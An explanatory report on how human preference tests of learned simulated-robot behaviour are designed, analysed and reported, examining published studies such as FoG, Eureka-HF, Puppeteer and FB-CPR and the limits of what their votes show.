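# Human preference tests of learned robot behaviour: how they are designed, analysed and reported, and how far they can be trusted

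## What a preference test of robot behaviour is and when researchers use one

A preference test of robot behaviour is a questionnaire in which people watch clips of trained robots, usually in pairs, and pick the one that shows more of a given quality. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to move in a "twisted" posture. They had no formula for checking whether its posture was twisted, so they asked ten people to watch videos and choose.

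People recognise "twisted" behaviour or a natural gait on sight, but nobody has captured either in a satisfactory formula. For such hard-to-specify behaviour, researchers use people's votes in place of the score they would use elsewhere in robotics, and those votes may be the only evidence that training succeeded.

### Basic terms

A policy is the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does. The twisted humanoid's policy takes in an image of 64 by 64 pixels and outputs 21 numbers that drive the body. A reward function is the formula that scores behaviour during training, and the policy learns to maximise that score. For a simulated cheetah that should run, the reward could be its forward speed. The return is the total reward from one attempt at the task, so a cheetah that receives 0.5 points at each of 200 steps has a return of 100. A rollout is a recording of one attempt,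 and a clip is a piece of a rollout cut to show to someone.

A training run is one complete training of a policy from a given random seed, the number that determines all the chance events in training. Yang and colleagues trained every method three times, using a different seed each time. The same method can produce a smooth walk from one seed and a shuffle from another, so a clip shows the result of one run rather than of the method in general.

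Most robot learning of this sort needs a separate reward function for each behaviour, but skill discovery does not. The policy receives a list of numbers as an extra input and earns reward when different lists lead to clearly different movements. For example, one list sends the humanoid north and another sends it west. The reward does not depend on whether the robot travels in a good way or a bad one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Do's and Don'ts* that a four-legged robot trained with METRA, a leading skill discovery method, moved mainly by rolling.

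### Why some behaviours resist a formula

It is easy to write a reward function that makes a robot walk, but much harder to write one that makes the walk look good. *NaviGait* (2025), a paper on two-legged robots, notes that simple objectives such as "go forward" tend to produce movement that may be neither safe nor visually appealing. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. To rule out the learning algorithm as the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along backwards and one that rocked in place. These behaved even more oddly but reached a comparable reward, which showed that the fault lay in the reward function.

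One obstacle to writing a better formula is that the quality it has to measure is partly subjective. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) compared one such formula, a carefully shaped reward function, with a human annotator's choices on 1,000 pairs of flight manoeuvres. The annotator called 76 pairs a tie, and the formula agreed with the annotator on 561 of the other 924, or 60.7%, when chance agreement would be about 50%. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the formula rather than to careless annotation. This explanation has some support, because a policy trained on human preferences flew the manoeuvre on the real machine. But with only one annotator, we can't tell how far these choices reflect what observers in general value.

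Another obstacle is that the quality depends on many joints at once. A twist, for example, depends on the relative positions of the hips, trunk and shoulders, so none of the humanoid's 21 outputs is enough to identify it. Even two simple goals can conflict. Kim and colleagues tried a hand-written reward for the cheetah that added points for running and subtracted points for flipping or rolling. The body movements needed for running sometimes triggered the penalty, and the cheetah never learned to run properly. Yang and colleagues also got poor results from a reward of this type. But both groups found that a hand-written rule did best when the robot only had to stay out of a hazardous area. The rule gave one point inside the safe region and none outside it, so it depended only on the robot's location, which, unlike a way of moving, can be described with one or two coordinates.

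A single frame also cannot show some qualities, such as a limp. The training signal that Yang and colleagues used scores one image at a time, and they list this as a limitation because it may miss behaviour that unfolds over time.

### Comparisons that train and comparisons that test

Human comparisons of robot clips have two quite different uses, and papers on the subject often contain both.

The better-known use is as training data. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), wanted to teach robots things for which they could not write a reward function, and their own illustrations were cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Their method runs three processes side by side:

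- The policy acts in the simulator and produces rollouts.
- A person sees two clips from these rollouts, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared.
- A neural network learns a reward function that predicts these answers, and the policy trains on that learned reward.

The link between reward and answer is a formula from the statistics of paired comparison, the Bradley-Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the predicted rewards summed over each clip, then

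P(person prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Equal sums give a predicted probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. People sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is clear, so Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

Researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, hiding the true reward from the learner. With 700 human answers per task, the method nearly matched ordinary training. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, collected in under an hour. Clips worked much better than single frames.

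Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper is the usual reference for comparing short clips, though the idea is older. They say that their way of asking closely follows Wilson and colleagues (2012), who had tested it only with simulated answers, and that Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014) had asked people to compare whole attempts. The combination of short clips, real non-expert judges and large neural networks was new in 2017. Later work has reduced the number of questions. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), a language model proposes candidate reward functions for a four-legged robot, and the user's answers to as few as four questions determine the final one.

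In this report, a preference test takes place after the policy is finished, and the votes do not change it. For example, *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) compared two finished humanoid controllers, one from a standard reward-maximising algorithm and one from the paper's own method, which draws on human motion. Raters saw both controllers on 45 tasks defined by a reward and 50 by a target pose, and said which looked more human.

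The final test is weaker evidence when the same people, or the same criterion, are used for both training and testing. Suppose a labeller likes high knees. The policy learns to lift its knees, and the labeller then prefers the new policy in the final test, which confirms only that training worked on this labeller. Any mistake the labeller makes about what a clip shows also enters the training and then passes the test. For the 2017 backflips, the researchers gave the feedback themselves, and their evidence of success was their own description and published videos. This does little harm for a backflip, since anybody can check the video, but it would do much more if the criterion were "natural" or "twisted".

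The shared criterion is harder to spot because it is often written into code. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) trained robots on preferences about safe movement. For most experiments they simulated the human with a hand-written reward function and used the same function to score how well the finished skills matched human wishes. A high score therefore shows that the method can recover a criterion from comparisons, but not that people hold that criterion. In a follow-up, *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) report that simulated and human labels differed 30% of the time in a simple navigation task, partly because people accepted paths that ended just outside the target region and the code rejected them. The human labels came from the researchers, who knew the task well, and outsiders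 might have differed from the code more often or less often.

The twisted humanoid is an intermediate case. During training, an image-and-text model compared each frame with the descriptions "twisted" and "stretched", and the questionnaire then used the word "twisted" too. It would be odd to test for another word, since the claim is about twisting. It matters more that people judged the clips, rather than the model that had steered the training. If that model had scored the finished clips, Yang and colleagues would have learned only that the policy had maximised its reward.

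### The parts of a test

Suppose a team has trained a four-legged robot to walk cautiously. A preference test of its work has seven parts:

- the claim, which is what the team wants to be able to say: the new policy walks more cautiously than the old one;
- the baseline, the policy or method that the new one has to beat, here the old policy;
- the question, in the exact words that the judges read;
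- the clips, together with the rule by which the team picked them from the rollouts;
- the judges, the people who answer;
- the count, normally a win rate, which is the share of judgements that favour one method, with a statement of whether ties are in it;
- the report, which has to let a stranger check all of this.

If 70 of 100 judgements favour the new policy, the team has learned how these judges answered this question about these clips. The team's claim, however, is about cautious walking. Validity is the degree to which the votes measure the quality in the claim. If the judges were responding to speed, for example, collecting more votes would not make the test more valid.

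### When to vote and when to measure

Researchers should count a behaviour when they can, rather than ask people to judge it. Yang and colleagues, for example, wanted a simulated cheetah to run without flipping over. In one version of the task, a chatbot wrote a rule that the robot has flipped if the angle of its front tip exceeds 90 degrees. In the harder version, where the policy sees only images, they reported the percentage of episodes in which the robot flipped. This was over 70% for METRA, more than 35% for DoDont (Kim and colleagues' method), 50% for a variant of DoDont with machine-labelled videos, and lowest for FoG, Yang and colleagues' own method. These counts cover every evaluated episode, cost almost nothing and don't depend on who does the counting.

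A count can still mislead on its own. Two of the other baselines rarely flipped either, because they hardly moved, so Yang and colleagues also measured how much ground the skills covered. Fall rate can be paired with distance covered for the same reason, since a robot that stands still never falls.

Measurement is also the only sound choice for anything a video does not show. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people rated from clips how well robots had completed their tasks. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores was 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks (1 would be perfect agreement). It was only 0.36 on Assistax, where robots assist a patient, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. The researchers attribute the drop to quantities that are hard to see or judge on video, such as contact force, or forward speed in a poor gait. One policy for scratching an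 itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Christiano and colleagues had earlier removed the penalty for large joint forces from their robot tasks because a human supervisor cannot see such forces.

Style is less clear-cut, since part of it may be measurable. *Learning Expressive Humanoid Locomotion from Monocular Runway Videos for Robot Fashion Shows* (2026) describes a robot trained to walk like a model on a catwalk. It completed 20 trials without a fall. Its steps were between −0.8 and 1.8 cm wide (a negative width means the feet crossed over), compared with 5.1 to 11.4 cm for the robot's standard walk. These widths show that the feet land close to a line, but not whether the walk looks like a model's, and the researchers leave an assessment by fashion experts to future work. *HuMBLE* (2026), on walking humanoids, uses closeness to recorded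 human motion as a proxy for style. This works if suitable recordings exist and if closeness to them is what people respond to, and only people can confirm the second condition.

Researchers use preference tests for claims about how behaviour looks to people. *SocialHumanoid* (2026), on robots that gesture while they speak, reports automatic metrics of rhythm and diversity but adds two blinded evaluations by human viewers, because the metrics cannot establish whether an intended emotion produces recognisable body language. Human judgements also have a practical use when methods train on different reward functions, because their returns are on different scales and cannot be compared directly. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) gives this as its reason for showing the finished policies to people under one shared set of instructions, though the viewers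 rated them from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two clips.

Many claims combine something that can be measured with something that people have to judge. "Walks naturally without falling" is one example, and it helps to split such a claim before writing the questionnaire, so that the simulator's log is used to count falls and the judges are asked only about naturalness. *ROOT* (2026) makes this split even for an automated judge. Its instructions tell the model to rate posture and limb coordination from video, but to check any apparent fall against the simulator's record.

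## Four published tests and what they found

Between 2023 and 2025, four groups that train simulated humanoids published preference tests in enough detail to trace the process from training method to votes. Each new method, unlike the baselines, had received information about how people want the robot to move, in the form of a description in words, a person's comments, or recordings of human movement. A win shows that this information had an effect people can see. It doesn't show that the new method uses the information better than another method would, because the tests included no other method with the same information.

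### A posture described in words

Yang and colleagues built FoG, the method behind the twisted humanoid, by adding one factor to METRA's reward. METRA learns a function, φ, that turns each state of the robot into a point in a small space, which has two dimensions for the humanoid. The policy receives a direction z in this space, and a step from state s to state s′ earns

skill reward = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

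This is the distance the step covers in the direction z. If z points along the first axis, and a step moves the point by 0.6 along that axis and 0.3 along the other, the reward is 0.6. The robot's posture is not part of the calculation. One step can move the point by at most 1, so the robot collects a high total only by reaching states many steps away.

The added factor depends on posture. It comes from CLIP, a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images together with text). CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a picture and a sentence that describes it get similar embeddings. Yang and colleagues wrote one sentence saying that the simulated humanoid is twisted and another saying that it is stretched. During training they measured how similar a frame is to each sentence by the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. The score of the frame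 is

f(s′) = 1 if the frame is closer to the wanted description, and α otherwise,

and the step now earns f(s′) × skill reward. The researchers choose α. At α = 1 FoG would be identical to METRA, and they set it to 0. The step in the example then earns 0.6 if it ends in a frame closer to "twisted" and nothing if it ends in one closer to "stretched". Mathematically, this amounts to changing METRA's measure of distance, so that a step into an untwisted posture counts as no movement.

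Because the reward is a product, the robot also gets no reward for lying still in a perfect twist. When Yang and colleagues rewarded the cheetah and a four-legged robot using only CLIP's scores, the policies learned only static postures. The method also depends on how accurate the scores are. The cheetah flipped over more often when the researchers reversed some of its scores at random.

The researchers drew ten skills at random from each of FoG and METRA and paired them at random. Ten participants were asked only to pick the most "twisted" video. They chose FoG 90% of the time, which could mean nine people in ten or 90 judgements in 100. The caption calls FoG "more desirable", which is not what the participants were judging. Both methods had learned to move in many directions, so FoG had not lost that ability by becoming more twisted.

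A second test asked participants which robot had the more "running" posture. No existing skill discovery method could teach the image-based humanoid to stand up, so Yang and colleagues made a variant called Puppet, in which a string above the head keeps the robot upright and moves with it. METRA's puppet wriggled about in a squat, while FoG's moved in what the researchers describe as more natural postures. Although 70% of participants chose FoG's puppet, 30% chose the squatting one, so the running posture was probably much less distinct than the twist.

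These comparisons can isolate the effect of the CLIP score fairly well. FoG uses METRA's code, and both methods trained for the same number of steps, so the score is the only planned difference. But METRA had no instruction to twist or run. On the humanoid it had also learned a rather stretched posture, which FoG's reward was designed to discourage, so it was easy to beat on this question. The votes support the claim that a short text can change a robot's posture in a way that people recognise, but they do not show whether CLIP does this better than a hand-written rule or a set of example videos.

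DoDont, which learns from example videos, would have been the natural method to compare with FoG. Yang and colleagues left it out because its original paper has no humanoid results, and they also had trouble obtaining demonstrations for a humanoid. They conclude cautiously that the result suggests FoG has the potential to guide robots towards subjectively defined behaviour.

### Comments from a person

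Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had a language model write the reward function. They cite a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results are sub-optimal. Eureka automates the trial and error:

- GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
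- A policy trains on each candidate, and a fixed task metric scores the finished policies.
- GPT-4 receives the best candidate, together with a summary of how each part of its reward developed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Each search takes five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so the final reward function for each task is the best of about 400 candidates. These reward functions outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks.

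However, the search can only be as good as the task metric, and Ma and colleagues point out that the metric may not match what people want. For a humanoid that should run, they replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments on the desired behaviour and what to correct. They call this version Eureka-HF, for human feedback.

Ma and colleagues then showed 20 users unfamiliar with the work two videos in random order, one of the Eureka-HF runner and one of a runner trained on the best original Eureka reward. A large majority preferred the Eureka-HF runner, although it ran a bit slower. The researchers observe that it had a safer and more stable gait, as the person giving feedback had asked, and conclude that comments in plain language can bring a reward function closer to human intentions.

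The 20 users had no part in the training, which makes this better evidence than the 2017 backflips. The baseline was also strong, since it had scored highest on the task metric in a long search.

The test's weak point is that it used only one pair of videos. Twenty people can tell us quite reliably which of two clips they prefer, but other clips of the two methods might have looked different. The users also gave an overall preference rather than judging a named quality. Because the two runners differed in speed as well as gait, we can't tell from the votes whether people responded to the stability that the comments had asked for or to the slower pace.

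### Recordings of human movement

The two larger tests concern methods that learn from motion capture, which records the positions of a person's body over time.

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (Hansen et al., 2024) presents Puppeteer, which divides control of a 56-joint humanoid between two policies. The researchers trained the lower policy to reproduce 836 recorded movements, which took about 12 days on one graphics card, and then froze it. It receives target positions for the head, hands and feet and drives the joints so that the body follows them. The upper policy uses camera images of the surroundings to set those targets, and trained for about four days on each task.

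In the five tasks that use the camera, the upper policy's reward is proportional to forward speed and includes nothing about looking natural. So any natural look has to come from the lower policy, which learned movement from recordings of people.

The baseline was TD-MPC2, a learning algorithm that builds a model of how the robot and its surroundings respond and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. Both levels of Puppeteer use the same algorithm and settings, but the baseline controls all 56 joints directly and uses no recordings. Two other algorithms had achieved no meaningful performance, so including them in the preference test would have been of little use.

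The judges were 46 undergraduate and graduate students from several universities. Each saw ten pairs of clips of about ten seconds, two pairs for each task, with the left and right positions chosen at random. The question was which motion appeared more "natural" and "human-like", and the instructions explained this as looking more like the behaviour of a real human. The students could choose the left clip, the right clip or "equally natural". This gives 92 judgements per task and 460 in all:

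| Task | Puppeteer more natural | Equally natural | TD-MPC2 more natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| Hurdles | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Walls | 89 | 2 | 1 |
| Gaps | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Stairs | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| All tasks | 449 | 9 | 2 |

With ties counted, Puppeteer's win rate is 97.6%. On six of the ten pairs all 46 students chose it.

The main text of the paper differs slightly from these counts. It gives 4% ties and 0% for the baseline, while the counts give 2.0% and 0.4%. It also describes the preference as especially pronounced on the stairs, where the baseline had learned to roll up the steps. Puppeteer actually received its fewest votes on that task, though it still won 86 of 92. Neither error affects the outcome, but both are good reasons to check the table of counts before quoting a percentage.

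Hansen and colleagues supported the votes with two measurements on the hurdles task, averaged over three training runs. An attempt ended when any part of the body other than the feet touched the floor, so its length measures how long the robot stayed on its feet. During training, attempts lasted an average of 100.6 steps for Puppeteer and 70.7 for TD-MPC2. At the end of training, torso height was 96 cm for Puppeteer and 85.9 cm for TD-MPC2.

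Both measurements agree with the votes, but they are only rough measures of naturalness, because a robot can stay upright and still move oddly. The first may also favour Puppeteer because it is an average over the whole of training, and Puppeteer began each task with a lower policy that could already control the body.

The researchers conclude that rewards alone are not enough to evaluate a policy. The votes strongly support this, since the two methods earned similar returns on four of the five tasks but their motion looked very different. The votes are weaker evidence for Puppeteer's two-level design. The baseline lacked both the second level and the recordings, so the votes cannot show which one made the motion look human.

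*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, by Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, describes a method called FB-CPR that learned from a much larger collection: 8,902 recordings with a total length of about 29 hours. It trains a single policy for many tasks. As in skill discovery, the policy receives a list of numbers z, which here encodes the task. For a new reward function r, the researchers compute

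z = average of r(s) × B(s) over a sample of states s,

where B(s) is a learned description of the state. States with a high reward count most in this average, and the policy can attempt the task at once, without further training.

During its one long training, the policy learns to choose actions a for which the following sum is high:

F(s, a, z) · z + w × Q(s, a, z).

The first term predicts the return on the task. The second predicts how closely the coming movement will resemble the recordings, and w is a weight the researchers choose. To measure resemblance, they train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish recorded states from the policy's own. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a state comes from a recording, the policy earns log(D / (1 − D)). A state equally likely to be either (D = 0.5) earns 0, a convincing one (D = 0.9) earns about 2.2, and an obviously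 artificial one (D = 0.1) loses about 2.2. When the two terms favour different actions, the policy gives up some return to stay closer to the way people move.

The reward-maximising baseline was TD3. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained it from scratch for every task and used the best of five training runs. The training used no recordings, and nothing in it encouraged TD3 to move like a person.

Fifty people compared clips of the two methods on the 45 reward tasks and 50 target poses. They judged whether each robot had solved the task or reached the pose and, separately, which of the two moved more naturally. The comparison of naturalness could also end in a draw or with neither chosen.

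| Judges' answers | 45 reward tasks | 50 target poses |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 succeeded | 49.8% | 87.2% |
| FB-CPR succeeded | 63.2% | 54.0% |
| TD3 more human-like | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| FB-CPR more human-like | 83.5% | 69.1% |
| Draw | 5.3% | 20.3% |
| Neither | 6.3% | 4.6% |

On the target poses, the judges' two answers favoured different methods. They judged that FB-CPR reached the pose only a little more than half the time, 33 percentage points less often than TD3, but they chose it as the more human-like more than ten times as often as TD3. If the researchers had asked only about human-likeness, FB-CPR would have looked like the clear winner, and readers would not have learned that it often missed the target.

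On the reward tasks, the judges favoured FB-CPR on both success and human-likeness, although TD3 had the higher average return (249.74 against 151.68). Tirinzoni and colleagues describe the two success rates as similar, although they are 13 points apart. They attribute the gap in human-likeness to reward functions that do not fully specify how the robot should move, and conclude that the recordings supply the missing information.

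For the poses, there was also an automatic check, which counts a success if the robot attains the pose at any moment. By that check, TD3 succeeded 98% of the time and FB-CPR 48%. The success rate according to the judges was about 11 points lower for TD3 and 6 points higher for FB-CPR. The judges may have wanted to see the pose held, or accepted a near miss. They may also have given the benefit of the doubt to a robot that moved like a person, in which case the two questions were less separate than they appear.

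FB-CPR and TD3 also differ in much more than their use of recordings. FB-CPR learns a single policy for all tasks, while TD3 trains a new one for each, and their learning algorithms are different. ASE, the earlier method most similar to FB-CPR, would have been a more informative comparison because it also learns one policy from recordings and can attempt new tasks without further training. FB-CPR clearly beat ASE on return (ASE averaged 105.73), but the human comparison was only with TD3. The test therefore shows that FB-CPR looks more human than a method trained without recordings of people, but not whether it looks more human than ASE.

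### What a natural look cost in return

A preferred policy with a lower return may have given up something that nobody wanted, or it may simply be worse at the task.

Puppeteer gave up very little return, matching the baseline, TD-MPC2, on four of the five camera tasks. On the stairs, TD-MPC2 got a higher return because it moved forward faster, but it did so by rolling. Puppeteer's lower return there doesn't matter if the goal is a humanoid that walks upstairs.

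The Eureka-HF runner is a less obvious case. People usually want a runner to be fast, so its loss of speed probably did make it somewhat worse, but most of the 20 users still preferred it. They might not prefer it for a use in which speed matters more than appearance.

For FB-CPR the cost was high and very uneven. Tirinzoni and colleagues break the return down by type of task. As a share of TD3's return, FB-CPR averaged:

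- 89% for standing and 87% for walking and running;
- 71% for sitting, lying and similar positions on the ground;
- 57% for raising the arms and 48% for crawling;
- 38% for jumping and 16% for a handstand.

FB-CPR does well when the recordings include plenty of similar movement and badly when they include little, and the researchers say that it struggles with movements far from the recordings. On the handstand, it earned only 16% of the available return, which means it largely failed the task, however human the robot looked. The overall human-likeness figure of 83.5% covers all 45 reward tasks, so it combines tasks that FB-CPR did nearly as well as TD3 with tasks that it mostly failed.

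Part of this loss in return is related to the size of the model. When the researchers enlarged FB-CPR from 25 to 288 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), its average return rose from 151.68 to 179.94, and its success rate on the target poses, as measured by the automatic check, rose from 48% to 66%. The loss in return that comes with looking human is therefore not fixed, and a comparison between two particular policies can overstate it.

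The returns of FoG and METRA can't be compared, because the two methods train on different rewards. The closest substitute is how much ground their skills cover, which showed no obvious loss in the humanoid test. Yang and colleagues did find a loss of coverage on a four-legged robot trained not to flip over. When frames that CLIP placed closer to flipping earned no reward (α = 0), the robot flipped in fewer than 20% of episodes but hardly left its starting point. When those frames earned a small reward (α = 0.1), it never flipped and covered far more ground. The α = 0 setting apparently did worse on both measures because it reduced exploration early in training.

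The table compares the four tests on their main points.

| | FoG | Eureka-HF | Puppeteer | FB-CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | METRA's reward multiplied by a CLIP score for posture | Reward function written by GPT-4 and revised after a person's comments | Upper policy trained on task reward, lower policy on 836 motion recordings | One policy trained for many tasks and for resemblance to 8,902 recordings |
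| Baseline | METRA, without any instruction about posture | Best original Eureka reward, without human comments | TD-MPC2, without recordings | TD3, trained separately for each task, without recordings |
| Clips | Ten random skills per method, paired at random | One pair | Ten pairs of about ten seconds, two per task | Both methods on 45 reward tasks and 50 target poses |
| Judges | 10 participants | 20 users unfamiliar with the work | 46 students | 50 evaluators |
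| Question | Which is most "twisted"? In Puppet: which posture is more "running"? | Which do you prefer? | Which is more "natural" and "human-like"? | Did each succeed? Which is more natural? |
| Result for the new method | 90% for "twisted", 70% for "running" | Preferred by a large majority | 449 of 460 judgements, with 9 ties | More human-like in 83.5% of reward comparisons and 69.1% of pose comparisons |
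| Measured performance | Both methods moved in many directions | Slightly slower | Similar return, lower on the stairs | 61% of TD3's return, 48% success on poses against 98% |
| Researchers' conclusion | Text can guide skills towards subjectively defined behaviour | Comments in words bring rewards closer to human intentions | Return alone is not enough to evaluate a policy | Recordings supply what reward functions leave out |

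## Choosing the comparison, the question and the answer options

A team should write down the claim it hopes to publish before choosing a baseline or a question. Suppose the team with the four-legged robot trained it on the text instruction "walk cautiously". The team might want to claim that the instruction changed the robot's gait, that its method follows instructions better than a rival method, or that people would rather share a corridor with this robot. Each claim needs its own baseline and question, and votes that support one claim may be irrelevant to the others.

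### The baseline

| Baseline | What a win supports | What a win leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same method without the instruction | The instruction had an effect that people can see | Whether another method would have made better use of it |
| A rival method with the same instruction | This method follows the instruction better | Whether either method follows it well |
| A policy trained on a hand-written reward | The method improves on that formula | Whether a more patient engineer could have written a better one |
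| A recording of a person, or of a robot that a person steers | The behaviour compares well with what a human produces | Whether the recording was a good example of human skill |

In the twisted-humanoid test, FoG beat METRA, a baseline that was not given the instruction, but Yang and colleagues could have used other baselines. For the cheetah they had also trained METRA+, which follows a hand-written reward, and FR-SAC, which learns from CLIP's scores alone. A hand-written reward for twisting, perhaps based on the angle between hips and shoulders, might have worked badly, but its loss to FoG would then have been evidence that the posture is hard to capture in a formula. DoDont was another option, despite the lack of humanoid demonstrations. The researchers had taken its demonstrations from trained FoG policies on the other tasks and might have done the same here with clips of FoG's twisted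 humanoid, although DoDont would then have been learning from its competitor's output.

*ROOT* tests a method that searches for a reward function by trial and error: a language model writes a candidate, a policy trains on it, and a video model describes what is wrong with the resulting behaviour. Human raters compared the finished policies with those of other methods that also use language models to design rewards and that received the same task descriptions. The three tasks were a four-legged "ant" crawling sideways like a crab, the same ant creeping forward like a spider, and a robot dog cantering. Raters preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of the comparisons.

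These percentages pool the votes against all the rivals, which makes them hard to interpret. If a method is judged 20 times against each of five rivals, and wins 14 times against four of them but only 4 times against the best one, its pooled win rate is 60%, even though people clearly prefer the best rival. On both ant tasks, ROOT scored lower than the leading method but higher than the other four on a measure of how well the feet followed the target pattern. On the crab task it scored 47.7%, against 65.2% for the leader and at most 32.3% for the rest. The researchers find it notable that raters still favoured ROOT, but the foot measure would lead us to expect a pooled vote in its favour. Only separate win rates could show whether raters disagreed with that measure.

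Giving each method the same instruction also does not guarantee an equal chance. Within a given simulator, every candidate reward received the same amount of training, but the number of candidates depended on each method's own procedure. CARD, one of the rivals, used far less computing power than ROOT, so part of its disadvantage may come from a shorter search.

When a robot's movement is compared with a person's, both clips must show a similar body, or the judges will recognise the person. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents HOCALT, a method that turns videos of a person handling objects into movements for a robot arm. The baseline was teleoperation, in which a person steers the arm with a virtual-reality headset and controllers. Judges saw a robot in both clips and did not know which method had produced which.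 Because remote steering is an awkward way to use an arm, a win over it does not show that HOCALT's movement looked better than that of a human hand.

To test whether a learned gait looks human, the team can compare it with motion capture replayed on the robot's body. A nearly even split in preferences would then be a success.

### The wording of the question

A question can name one trait, ask for an overall preference, or ask which clip better matches a written description. The difference matters when results are reported. Yang and colleagues asked participants to choose the most "twisted" video, but wrote in the results caption that people picked FoG as "more desirable".

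The figure's wording may come from FoG's score function, which rates how desirable each frame is, meaning how well it fits the intention the researchers wrote down. A twisted posture counts as desirable here because they asked for one. The main text correctly describes the votes as judgements of which robot was more twisted. But someone who reads only the figure will conclude that people liked FoG's humanoid better, although the researchers didn't ask them that.

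The three wordings would have supported different conclusions:

- **"Which is more twisted?"** A win shows that the text instruction produced a posture that people recognise. It is no evidence that anybody wants a twisted humanoid.
- **"Which do you prefer?"** A win shows that these judges liked FoG's clips better, for whatever reason. FoG could also lose this vote while doing exactly what its instruction required, since many people may find a twisted robot unpleasant. A loss would therefore not count against the method's ability to follow text.
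- **"Which better matches the description 'The simulated humanoid robot is twisted'?"** A win shows that FoG followed this instruction better than METRA did. With so short a description, the judges would probably answer much as they did when asked about "twisted".

This mismatch matters to the paper's larger argument because Yang and colleagues introduce FoG as a remedy for methods that learn undesirable behaviour by ignoring human preferences. For the cheetah that flips over, following the instruction is nearly the same as doing what people prefer, because a flip can damage the robot. The two differ for the humanoid, and the votes on "twisted" concern only whether it followed the instruction.

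Asking about a single trait can also lead judges to ignore everything else. FR-SAC, which learned only static postures on other tasks, might have won the humanoid test with a robot that lay perfectly twisted but motionless. The question suits FoG only because the researchers checked separately that its skills moved the robot from place to place.

A longer description can cover the other qualities too, but judges then have to weigh them against each other. ROOT's raters saw a description of the behaviour and chose the video that better matched it. In the crab task, the ant should crawl sideways, with coordinated legs and a low, stable body. Suppose one robot moves sideways with its body too high, while the other stays low but drifts forwards. Each judge has to decide which fault is worse, and a team can't tell from the vote how they decided. To find out more, the team can follow the overall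 question with separate questions about direction and posture.

*Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) examines how studies of human-robot interaction use rating questionnaires. It similarly recommends that each statement measure only one idea. The question "Which robot walks more cautiously and more naturally?" breaks this rule, because a cautious walk may look unnatural.

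They also describe a bias towards agreement. In one experiment they cite, 60% of participants agreed with a positively worded question, and 60% also agreed when the researchers reworded it negatively. The question "Do you agree that this robot walks cautiously?" is open to that bias. Asking participants to choose between two clips largely avoids it, because there is no statement to agree with.

A reversed question can still be a useful check. If some of Yang and colleagues' participants had been asked to choose the more "stretched" robot instead, METRA should have won. But "stretched" is not the exact opposite of "twisted", and Schrum and colleagues warn that reversed items can confuse people when the wording is not an exact opposite. Asking "Which is less twisted?" would be safer.

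### Whether to give the judges criteria

Judges who receive only a word may interpret it differently. Given "twisted", one may look for a rotated trunk and another for tangled limbs. Giving judges criteria reduces this variation, but they can also infer from the criteria which clip is supposed to win.

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) gave eight participants criteria for rating clips of simulated robots, then used the ratings to train a reward function. One robot was an arm that had to bring its tip to a red target and keep it there. The researchers told participants that slow, controlled movement was preferable to fast, unstable movement, and gave them a ranking of behaviours. Staying near the target throughout was best, followed by reaching it several times, then reaching it once and leaving. Never approaching the target or moving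 much too fast was worst.

This is reasonable for training, because the researchers already have a goal and use the labels to teach it to the robot. The same guidance would spoil a final test. Suppose our team's new policy walks at 0.4 metres per second and the old one at 0.8, and the team tells the judges in the instructions that slower movement is more cautious. If the judges then choose the new policy 95% of the time, they have only compared two speeds, which the simulator's log records more accurately. The team still doesn't know whether the walk looks cautious to anyone who hasn't read the instructions.

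People given the same criteria can still answer differently. Kharyal and colleagues let participants choose how many rating categories to use, and participants used anywhere from 4 to 12. Ratings also varied substantially from person to person, despite the shared guidance.

In the HOCALT study, Shi and colleagues gave ten judges three criteria: how reasonable the robot's behaviour was; how stable, safe and repeatable its trajectory was; and how suitable the clip was as high-quality data for training robots. The judges combined all three criteria in a single answer. The researchers conclude that people generally perceived HOCALT's movements as more reasonable and stable. But "reasonable" and "stable" are words from the instructions, and readers can't tell from the votes which criterion decided them.

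Two of the criteria were also hard to judge from a clip. One successful attempt does not show whether a robot could repeat it. Suitability as training data can be measured, and Shi and colleagues did so by training three learning algorithms on each kind of data. Over the 11 tasks, policies trained on HOCALT's data succeeded in 386 of 660 trials and those trained on teleoperated data in 376. Judges who expressed a preference chose HOCALT about four times as often as teleoperation, but whatever they preferred about it made little difference to how well the trained policies performed.

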